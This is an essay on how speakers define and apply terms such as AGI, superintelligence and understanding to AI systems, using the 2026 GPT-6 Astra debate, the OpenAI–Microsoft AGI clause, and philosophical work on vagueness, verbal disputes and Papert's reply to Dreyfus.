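# Standards for attributing mind, understanding and general intelligence to AI

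## What a standard for mind or intelligence consists of

People have argued since the first electronic computers about whether a machine could think, understand or be intelligent. Part of the argument is about what machines can do, and tests can settle much of that. The rest is about what "intelligent", "understands" and "has a mind" mean. These terms come from ordinary talk about people and animals, where nobody has to spell out the conditions for using them. Someone who applies them to a computer program has to supply those conditions. A speaker's *standard* is the full set of conditions a system must meet before the speaker will apply such a term to it. Two people given the same test results can reach opposite verdicts because their standards differ, and often neither has written the standard down.

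### One system and two verdicts

On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that can operate a computer, write software and carry out long pieces of office work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system that does well across the wide range of tasks people can do. He left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified, and closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, whose hardware OpenAI used to train Astra, announced on X that AGI had arrived (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived'*).

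ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, had tested the same model on its ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by trial and error how each game works and what counts as winning. Astra beat every earlier model on it, and the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra on OpenAI's launch page. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

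Brockman's verdict was softer than many headlines suggested. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Asked there whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

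Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes AI researcher Gary Marcus's complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". The complaint seems right about Huang and mostly right about Brockman. It is hard to think of an observation that would prove either man wrong. ARC Prize, by contrast, published a definition, a human comparison and the conditions of the test, so an outsider can at least check the basis for its refusal.

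### The five parts

A complete standard consists of the property claimed, the reference group, the threshold, the rule for combining results across tasks, and the evidence accepted, and the Astra case depends on all five.

The property is what the speaker attributes to the system. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's definition does not depend on how a system acquired its skills. A system able to do most jobs when released, but unable to learn a new one, would be AGI under the charter's definition and not under ARC Prize's.

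The reference group is the set of people with whom the speaker compares the system. ARC Prize tested its games on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for puzzle skill. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Because this excludes players who never finished, the baseline is probably a little harder to beat than "a typical person" suggests. In the more generous of ARC Prize's two main set-ups, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. The same moves might have fallen short if ARC Prize had compared Astra with the player who used the fewest actions on each level.

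A standard also has a threshold, the point on its scale at which it counts as met. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases OpenAI's old definition as a system that can do all economically valuable work "as well as or better than humans". OpenAI's charter uses the word "outperform", so a system exactly level with human workers would meet the paraphrased threshold but not the original one. The paraphrase also changes "most" work to "all" work.

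The fourth part of a standard is the rule that turns many results into one verdict, such as requiring a pass on "most" tests or on "all" of them. Astra's launch scores show that the choice of rule can change the verdict. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on software, and 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Business Standard gives 72.6% for operating a computer, 59.3% for realistic office tasks and 41.4% for automating multi-step workflows. If the pass mark is 70%, Astra passes on the average of the five scores, which is about 74%, but fails if it must reach 70% on every test. The average shouldn't be taken seriously as a measurement, since a point on one of these tests is not worth a point on another. Marcus has a ten-point definition of AGI and says Astra meets only one or two of the points. By his count,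 Astra fails under nearly any rule, so someone who disagrees with him has to dispute the list or the count.

The last part of a standard is the evidence it accepts, meaning which observations count and under what conditions. ARC Prize tested Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, so whether someone concludes that Astra has effectively solved the test or is still well short of that depends on which results they accept.

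The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Brockman, talking to Stratechery about memory in general, said that how a system stores what it has learned is a detail. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, so he would presumably count the higher score.

ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI even on the higher score, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and the world outside them mostly does not. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before seeing Astra's results, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Both sides accept the scores, but they differ on which property they have in mind and how much evidence a set of closed games can provide for it.

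### From AGI to superintelligence

By late November 2026, some in the same industry had moved on to claims of superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and found the steps valid. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk declared on X that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant.

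Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered with two counterexamples, printed in full in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained 8-year-old can do. One user fairly replied that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, which LeCun's 20-hour figure leaves out.

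LeCun and Musk disagree about the combining rule; LeCun's reply did not dispute the proof. Musk treats one enormous result as enough to settle the verdict, while LeCun thinks a few glaring failures are enough to block it. The usual meaning of the word favours LeCun. News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) describes superintelligence as the ability to outperform the best humans in virtually every field, and mathematics is only one field. Musk's defenders could still answer that driving is a bodily skill and does not belong on the list, but that would be an argument about the property rather than the combining rule.

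Other executives chose their tenses more carefully. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 1 December that the company's *next* class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He was making a grand forecast and made no claim about the systems that existed then.

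### What each word claims

| Term | What a speaker claims by using it |
| --- | --- |
| General intelligence | The ability to do well across a wide range of tasks and situations, including new ones |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | An artificial system with general intelligence, usually but not always at human level |
| Superintelligence | Intelligence that greatly exceeds that of humans in nearly all domains |
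| Mindedness | Having mental states at all, such as beliefs, goals or understanding |
| Understanding | Grasping what words mean or how a thing works, beyond giving the right response |
| Consciousness | Having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system |

Superintelligence implies general intelligence, but not vice versa. A chess program that beats every living player has neither. Understanding and consciousness each imply mindedness, since both are mental states or consist of them. Mindedness doesn't require general intelligence of the human kind. A dog has goals and beliefs about where its food is, and most people would say it has experiences too, yet nobody thinks it has that kind of intelligence. Mindedness without consciousness is a stranger idea, but we say that a woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France.

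The contested step is the inference from ability to mind. A speaker can claim that a system is AGI without claiming that it has a mind. Brockman comes close to doing this in the Stratechery interview. He places OpenAI in the AGI era, but also says that people matter because they have feelings, and that his team thinks hard about whether to describe its models as persons or as tools. ARC Prize puts "understand" in quotation marks when it writes about models that understand a game. Philosophers disagree about whether a system could actually have the abilities without a mind. Some hold that a system with the full range of abilities, organised in the right way, thereby has beliefs and goals. Others think that something with no mental states at all could produce the same behaviour. Test scores can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a score would be evidence of.

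When a word has this many related senses, it is easy to switch between them in the middle of an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. Logicians call this *equivocation*. Suppose Mia is six and tall, and tall people can reach the top shelf. It does not follow that Mia can reach it, because the first premise compares her with other six-year-olds and the second is about adults. The same mistake occurs when someone calls a model intelligent because it passes many kinds of test, adds that intelligent beings understand what they say, and concludes that the model understands what it says. The second premise seems plausible because, in people, passing tests and understanding usually go together.

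The same ambiguity can lead two speakers to disagree even though both may be right. One remedy is to replace the disputed word with the standard itself. For example, Brockman and ARC Prize could both accept the sentence "Astra learns closed games in fewer moves than the median player who finishes them."

### Turing's substitute question and the origin of "AGI"

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that if common usage fixed the meaning of the words, the question would have to be answered with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. A standard such as "most people's AGI threshold" is close to such a poll. In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead.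 Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

In this *imitation game*, the only evidence is typed conversation, and the threshold is the interrogator's rate of error when a man plays instead of a machine. The game does not define the property to be attributed. Turing offered it as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, though Brockman told Stratechery that Turing defined a machine that passes as intelligent, and many people remember the paper that way. Turing also granted that a machine might lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

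The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came much later. By the 1990s most AI research went into programs for single tasks, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain. It caught on only after the computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s as a book title. Goertzel and others wanted a name that would distinguish the field's old ambition from single-task programs, or "narrow AI".

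The term "general intelligence" worked well as a contrast with narrow systems. A chess program was clearly narrow, and nobody needed to say how many tasks a general system must master, how well, or compared with whom. Astra drafts contracts, fills in tax forms and learns games that are new to it, so it is not narrow on any reading, and the contrast alone no longer settles whether a system is generally intelligent. Deciding that now requires a standard that specifies the number of tasks, the level of performance and the comparison group.

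## How the standard changes with the speaker

Most people who make claims about AGI use the term for a particular purpose, and they fill in the missing conditions to suit it. OpenAI needed the term to state its mission, while critics of the industry need a standard that a machine can fail. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, points out that no definition of the term is universally accepted. Still, several of the people who use it most have been fairly exact about what they mean.

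### Five definitions and their uses

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms human workers at most valuable work. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, and it wrote the definition to state its mission of making sure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The definition also supported the charter's promise to stop competing with any careful rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, since keeping that promise requires knowing when a rival is close. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. A highly intelligent system that could not do a job might meet this description but not the charter's definition. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Altman published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI than the charter did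 and more on present problems.

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, sets a lower bar. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. The next level is "full AGI", which would cover everything human minds have achieved, including new physics and great symphonies, and the level after that is superintelligence. He has also co-written a scheme that grades systems by level. Legg mostly uses minimal AGI for forecasting, and he has said for years that there is about an even chance of reaching it by 2028.

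In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, Gary Marcus defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence or beyond it. He doesn't say which humans he has in mind. Reliability matters most in this definition, because Marcus has long complained that language models do a task well and then fail at a nearly identical one. He uses the definition to hold companies to their claims, and in the same letter he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029.

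Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term "AGI" because of its "sci-fi baggage and hype", as quoted in Arena Magazine. He prefers "powerful AI", which he defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The magazine adds that this too will sound like science fiction to nearly everyone. Three of the five fields he lists, programming, mathematics and engineering, have no Nobel Prize, so "Nobel Prize winner" is a figure of speech for someone at the top of a profession. His definition also requires the system to work alone for days or weeks, and to run as millions of copies at many times human speed. The copying requirement has no human equivalent, because people can't be copied.

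Amodei wrote the definition in 2024 for an essay on the benefits of AI. He repeats it in *The Adolescence of Technology* because this is the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. The definition suits that purpose quite well, since a threshold at the level of a typical office worker would not help someone worried about what a "country of geniuses" might do. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks systems that meet it may arrive within one to two years.

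Jensen Huang has used more than one standard for AGI. Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot about where AI is* (2026) reports that in 2023 he defined it as software able to pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected it within five years. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it for him instead as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said he thought we had already achieved it, though TechSpot highlighted his caveat that Fridman had said "a billion" and "didn't say forever."

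With that caveat, the standard now compares AI with successful founders, a group that excludes almost everyone alive, but one company that collapses a week later is enough to meet it. If a hundred thousand software agents each launched an app and one app briefly caught on, the standard would be met, but the success would be very weak evidence of that agent's ability. Huang used this definition to answer an interviewer's question.

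| Speaker | Reference group | Threshold | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Human workers | Better than them at most economically valuable work | Stating a mission, and when to stop competing |
| Shane Legg | A typical person | Able to do the cognitive things people typically can | Forecasting |
| Gary Marcus | Humans, without saying which | Comparable flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability | Testing the industry's claims |
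| Dario Amodei | Nobel Prize winners | Smarter across most relevant fields | Fixing the level of AI that his essays are about |
| Jensen Huang, 2023 | People of normal intelligence | Reasonably competitive on tests | Forecasting |
| Jensen Huang, March 2026 | Founders of large technology companies | One company worth over $1 billion, even briefly | Answering an interviewer |

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

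For about seven years, a great deal of money depended on one of these definitions. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained rights to its "pre-AGI" technology. Those rights would lapse if OpenAI reached AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements and observes that a contract that depends on AGI's arrival needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter.

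In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported the terms of an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The agreement reportedly said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test in OpenAI's charter, so a system would have had to outperform people at most economically valuable work and also be able to earn that much.

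The profit condition fails as an account of general intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, largely by selling advertisements, which is not evidence that its ad business can think. A system that could do every human job might fail the condition if rivals sold equally good systems cheaply. But the parties needed a trigger that would not lead to a lawsuit, and accountants can measure profits. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters. Issuers of these bonds have moved towards triggers that are hard to dispute, such as the wind speed at a named place.

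On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). A declaration would now have fewer consequences, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Confirmation by the panel would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that access had not already expired in 2030. The companies did not announce what definition the panel would apply. They said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition was unchanged, but outsiders had never seen it. The agreement did set numerical limits on computing power, which would apply to Microsoft's models if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before any declaration.

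The clause ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that its own licence would be non-exclusive and run to 2032. OpenAI published the same terms. Neither list of terms mentions AGI or the panel, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The two companies had tried an ability test, a profit test and a panel of experts before choosing a contract that doesn't mention AGI.

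### Vagueness

One explanation for this variety is that "AGI" is vague, in the way "bald" and "heap" are. Suppose a system comfortably meets Legg's standard, and then loses one small ability, such as reading a clock with hands. That loss alone doesn't seem enough to stop it being AGI. But if no single loss is enough, we would have to keep calling the system AGI even after it had lost so many abilities that it could do almost nothing. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and they disagree about what it shows. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp cut-off which nobody can know, so when two speakers disagree about a borderline case, one is right and the other is wrong. Others think borderline cases have no correct answer.

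Vagueness creates trouble near a boundary. Two people who disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald will still agree about a man with a full head of hair, and they tend not to hold firm views on borderline cases. Huang and Marcus do hold firm views about Astra. Even if Legg's and Amodei's definitions each had an exact list of tasks and an exact pass mark for every task, Legg's would still compare AI with a typical person and Amodei's with a Nobel laureate. Vagueness explains some hesitation over "typically" and "comparable", but not why the speakers chose different reference groups.

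### Context-sensitivity

A word can also have a precise use that changes with the conversation. In a given context, for example, "tall" means at or above a minimum height for a particular comparison class, so a speaker in one context can call six-year-old Mia tall and a speaker in another can deny it without contradicting the first. "Intelligent" seems to behave in the same way, although it depends on many scales rather than one.

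The American philosopher David Lewis described how such minimums move in his 1979 paper *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. He compared a conversation to a baseball game, with a score that includes what the speakers take for granted and how precise they have to be. Unlike a baseball player, a speaker can often change the score by acting as if it were different. If someone says "France is hexagonal" and nobody objects, the required precision drops until the sentence is acceptable. Lewis called this accommodation. If someone then insists that Italy isn't really shaped like a boot, the required precision goes up again, and the sentence about France is no longer acceptable.

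Lewis also noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall. A pedant who points out bumps in a flat road usually gets his way, because everyone can see the bumps and ignoring them afterwards feels like cheating. Lewis replied that the pedant may be right under the new standard without showing that the earlier speaker was wrong under the old one. LeCun's reply to Musk about teenage drivers looks a bit like the pedant's objection, since it raises the standard by mentioning a failure that is then hard to ignore. But the answer "you changed the score" only works if Musk's standard was reasonable, which is doubtful given the usual meaning of "superintelligence".

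Christoph Kelp gives a similar account of understanding in *Understanding Phenomena* (2015). He defines maximal understanding of a subject as complete and fully connected knowledge of it, and people understand the subject better the closer they come to this maximum. Saying simply that someone "understands" means that they are close enough to do the tasks that matter in the context. A primary school teacher can therefore truly say that a nine-year-old understands photosynthesis, even though a university examiner could truly deny it. Likewise, an office manager might say that a program understands customers' complaints because it sends each one to the right department, while a psychologist who wants to know whether it could explain the complaints to someone else might say it doesn't.

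Opponents of this kind of contextualism say that "understands" means the same thing in every context, and that the teacher is speaking loosely or that her remark is merely good enough for the occasion. A more important limit for AI is that contextualism only addresses how much understanding is enough. Many critics of language models think the models have none, in which case they would fail even the lowest standard.

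For AGI, I doubt that context explains as much as it does for "tall". Lewis's score is shared by people who are talking to one another. Huang wrote for his followers on X and Marcus answered through the press, so they had no common score to adjust. People also resolve disagreements about "tall" as soon as someone adds "for a six-year-old", but Marcus complained that Huang hadn't said what he meant by AGI, rather than accepting that Huang was right in his own sense of the word. And some uses need a fixed meaning, such as the contract with Microsoft, where the term affects when revenue-share payments stop.

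### One property or two

The remaining possibility is that the speakers are talking about the same property and some of them are wrong about it. People used colour and weight to identify gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. A merchant who trusted colour and a chemist who trusted acid were testing for the same metal, and the merchant was wrong if he mistook pyrite for gold. If general intelligence is a real feature of minds with a nature of its own, the definitions may likewise be rival tests for it. Legg has treated it this way. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and tried to state what they had in common, which they took to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Whether all 70 describe a single property is an open question that a list of definitions can't answer.

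The philosopher David Chalmers offered a test for telling these cases apart in his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*. The two sides stop using the contested word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was about more than a word; otherwise, it was probably merely verbal. In a classic example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because everyone agrees that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never gets behind its back.

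The same test can be applied to the standard Huang accepted in March 2026 and the one Marcus gave in 2022. The ban has to cover "AGI", "general intelligence" and "intelligent", or the word will come back as a synonym. Huang accepts the sentence "An AI agent could now build a company that is worth a billion dollars for a short time." Marcus may well not, but he could accept it without changing his position, since a brief success isn't reliability, so this is not what he was denying. Marcus does reject the sentence "Today's systems deal with unfamiliar situations as reliably as people do." Huang's standard doesn't commit him to it, and "you didn't say forever" suggests that he wasn't claiming anything of the sort. Most of the dispute is therefore verbal, though they would have a real disagreement if Huang said the second sentence was true.

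Legg and Marcus both compare machines with ordinary human abilities. Legg would presumably give a probability near one half to the prediction that "by the end of 2028, some artificial system will do nearly all the cognitive tasks that ordinary people do, about as reliably as they do." Marcus, judging by his bet, would give it a much lower probability. They disagree even when the prediction leaves out the term "general intelligence", and at the end of 2028 they can check who was right.

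One limit of the test is that a dispute about a word can be worth having even when the parties agree on everything else. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), discuss an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the great athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone agrees how fast the horse ran, but they disagree about how we should use "athlete", and so about which achievements deserve that kind of honour. Huang and Marcus may be having a similar dispute, because investors and lawmakers react to the words "AGI has arrived" and not to a paragraph about start-ups.

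Chalmers also allowed that some words are so basic that no simpler ones can replace them, and he thinks "conscious" may be one. If we bar "conscious", "experience", "feel" and every closely related word, two people who disagree about whether a program is conscious may be unable to state their disagreement, but that doesn't mean they agree. Barring words is therefore a more useful test for claims about AGI than for some claims about mindedness.

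### The cost of being wrong

Speakers can also share a definition and evidence but act in opposite ways, because they would face different losses from a mistake. Suppose someone must decide whether to treat a system as having some property. Let *p* be their credence that it has the property, which is the probability they assign to this, from 0 to 1. Let *C_fp* be the loss from a false positive, which is treating the system as having the property when it lacks it. Let *C_fn* be the loss from a false negative, which is treating it as lacking the property when it has it. Assume that correct choices carry no loss.

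Treating the system as having the property goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_fp*. Treating it as lacking the property has an expected cost of *p* × *C_fn*. The first choice is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *C_fp* < *p* × *C_fn*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_fp* / (*C_fp* + *C_fn*).

The fraction on the right is the credence needed to act, not the level of ability a system needs to count as AGI. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a false positive causes a loss of 1 and a false negative causes a loss of 9, the needed credence is 1/10, or 0.1. If the losses are 9 and 1, it is 0.9.

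Suppose two people each have a credence of 0.3 that a system has some property. The first assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly treating the system as having the property and a loss of 9 to wrongly treating it as lacking the property. Her expected losses are 0.7 and 2.7 respectively, so she acts as if the system has the property. The second assigns losses of 9 and 1, which makes his expected losses 6.3 and 0.3, so he acts as if it doesn't. They have the same credence, though an observer might conclude from their actions that they disagree about the system.

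When the question is moral consideration, the relevant property is a mind that can be harmed, with experiences or interests of its own, rather than AGI. A false negative means mistreating such a being, perhaps in millions of copies. A false positive means giving up useful work, or giving software concern that people and animals needed. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023) that we should give a being some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is conscious, and they suggest one in a thousand as a possible cut-off. Under the formula, acting at 0.001 amounts to treating neglect as 999 times as bad as needless care. That weighting is easier to defend when the care is a small burden. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations, which barely affects users. Legal rights for software would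 be a far greater burden, so the same credence might justify the first step but fall well short of justifying the second.

It is often better to take safety precautions too early than too late, because an unnecessary precaution usually does less harm than a missing one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against misuse for weapons, while saying that it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them. Unnecessary protections of this kind cost money and annoy some users. For a hospital deciding whether a model is good enough at medicine to prescribe drugs unsupervised, a false positive is the more harmful mistake, so the hospital should want a credence nearer 0.9. It is consistent for one person to think it 30% likely that a model has expert knowledge of biology, guard against it as if it had, and refuse to rely on it.

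None of this changes what the system is. The harm a mistake would do appears only on the right-hand side of the formula. The credence on the left should come from evidence about the system, and doubling the harm adds no evidence. It is an error to infer "it is conscious" from "we should treat it as conscious", or "it doesn't understand anything" from "don't trust it yet".

An old objection is that the separation is less clean than this. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that "strong enough" depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that scientists needn't accept anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences. In practice people do say "it's AGI" or "it isn't", and Rudner has a point about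 how they decide. But even if he is right, the consequences of a mistake affect what a careful person should assert, not whether the machine has the property. Jeffrey's advice seems better for public argument about AI, because if speakers give a probability and a view of the consequences separately, listeners can accept one and reject the other.

### Commercial interest

Some critics think this is too charitable and that money explains the definitions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term and does not name a coherent set of technologies. They think talk of AGI, including warnings that it may destroy us, makes products look more powerful than they are and helps raise money for them.

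Some statements about AGI have matched the speaker's commercial interests. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, reports that Huang's September post began by mentioning Astra's training on Nvidia's chips. TechSpot makes the charge of self-interest in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. While the Microsoft clause was in force, views of AGI also matched each company's interests under the contract. OODA Loop summarises a press report in which OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, which would have freed the company from obligations, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it.

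Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was similar. Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk's Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Musk was competing to build AGI through his own company, xAI, when he asked for a legal determination on whether OpenAI's models were approaching it, and that the answer had consequences for OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

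A speaker's motive for making a claim weakens their word as evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Huang would announce AGI with probability 0.9 if it had arrived and 0.8 if it had not. A listener who began with a credence of 0.3 should move to about 0.33 on hearing him. The announcement is very weak evidence for AGI, but it is not evidence against it, so a listener would be mistaken to drop to 0.1 because Huang sells chips.

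Commercial motives are also a weaker predictor of what people say about AGI than they seem. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI while the clause was in force, but it never did, and Brockman's remarks came more than four months after the companies had dropped the clause. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons not to declare AGI, such as avoiding a fight with its biggest shareholder, but if commercial interest can explain both a declaration and its absence, we can't learn much about either from it. Nor does it explain the charter's definition, which mentions economic value but came a year before the Microsoft deal. Critics have commercial interests too, because they sell books and newsletters. Few people would think that this refutes Marcus, and Huang's commercial interests shouldn't count as a refutation of his claims either.

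Bender and Hanna's charge is stronger against the choice of a definition than against the verdict that follows from it. Definitions are not true or false in the way verdicts are, so it is reasonable to ask whose interests a definition serves. Some agent may even be able to build a short-lived billion-dollar company, but most people who read "AGI has arrived" will probably imagine something closer to Legg's typical person. A speaker who knows this and leaves out the definition can mislead them without saying anything false.

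## The confusion of human-level with superhuman ability

People can also change the reference group partway through an argument without noticing. "As good as a human" might mean as good as a typical adult, or as good as the best person at each task, a standard no one meets. Someone who shifts from the first meaning to the second will fault a machine for weaknesses that everybody has. Someone might also show that a machine matches ordinary people and then credit it with powers that no person has.

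### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared AI researchers with alchemists. He thought they had mistaken a few early successes, such as a good checkers program, for progress towards intelligence in general. Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, replied with a long and bad-tempered memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Its subtitle is "A Budget of Fallacies", and Papert called one of them the "superhuman human fallacy".

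Papert thought that people commit this fallacy when they use words like "infinite" loosely about themselves. They say that human behaviour is infinitely variable, or that humans know infinitely many facts, and so exaggerate the distance between people and existing robots. Most of them also imagine computer programs as simpler than they are. Someone who makes both mistakes will find it absurd that a robot could ever take dictation as well as a secretary.

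Papert's main example is a bet on a horse race. Dreyfus had pointed out that a bettor can usually go by the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but that other facts sometimes decide the race. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A machine that examined every fact of this sort would never finish its calculation, and a machine that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert took Dreyfus to be arguing as follows:

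1. A finite machine must ignore some facts that might be relevant.
2. So it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human.
3. So it is not intelligent.

Papert agreed that a finite machine can't examine an infinity of facts, but objected that people can't either. Suppose Ann has heard about the allergy and Ben has heard about the fight. Each wins when the fact they know decides the race. Each therefore sometimes does worse than another intelligent human, but nobody would conclude that Ann and Ben are not intelligent. To conclude that the machine is not intelligent because it sometimes does worse, we need the extra premise that an intelligent being never does worse than any intelligent human. Only a bettor who always knew every relevant fact could be sure of meeting that condition.

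Papert accuses Dreyfus of equivocation, because Dreyfus proves his conclusion in one sense of "intelligent" and uses it in another. If "intelligent" means infallible, the conclusion is true, and Papert remarks that it would be easy to give a better proof of it. But then it is no criticism of people who were trying to build a machine with ordinary intelligence. To criticize them, Dreyfus needs the ordinary sense of the word, and in that sense his argument fails.

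Papert quotes the key sentence about the race almost exactly, writing "it" where the RAND Corporation's 1965 printing of Dreyfus's paper has "the machine". In another passage he has Dreyfus mock the assumption that "intelligence is a continuum", where the 1965 text has "thinking". Neither change affects the argument. More significantly, his quotation about the goldenrod starts just after Dreyfus grants that a machine using only the usual facts might do "better than an average handicapper", meaning an average person who works out horses' chances. The omission makes Dreyfus look more careless than he was, but the missing words support Papert's argument. If a machine can bet better than the average handicapper and its occasional failures still count against its intelligence, the standard is well above average human betting.

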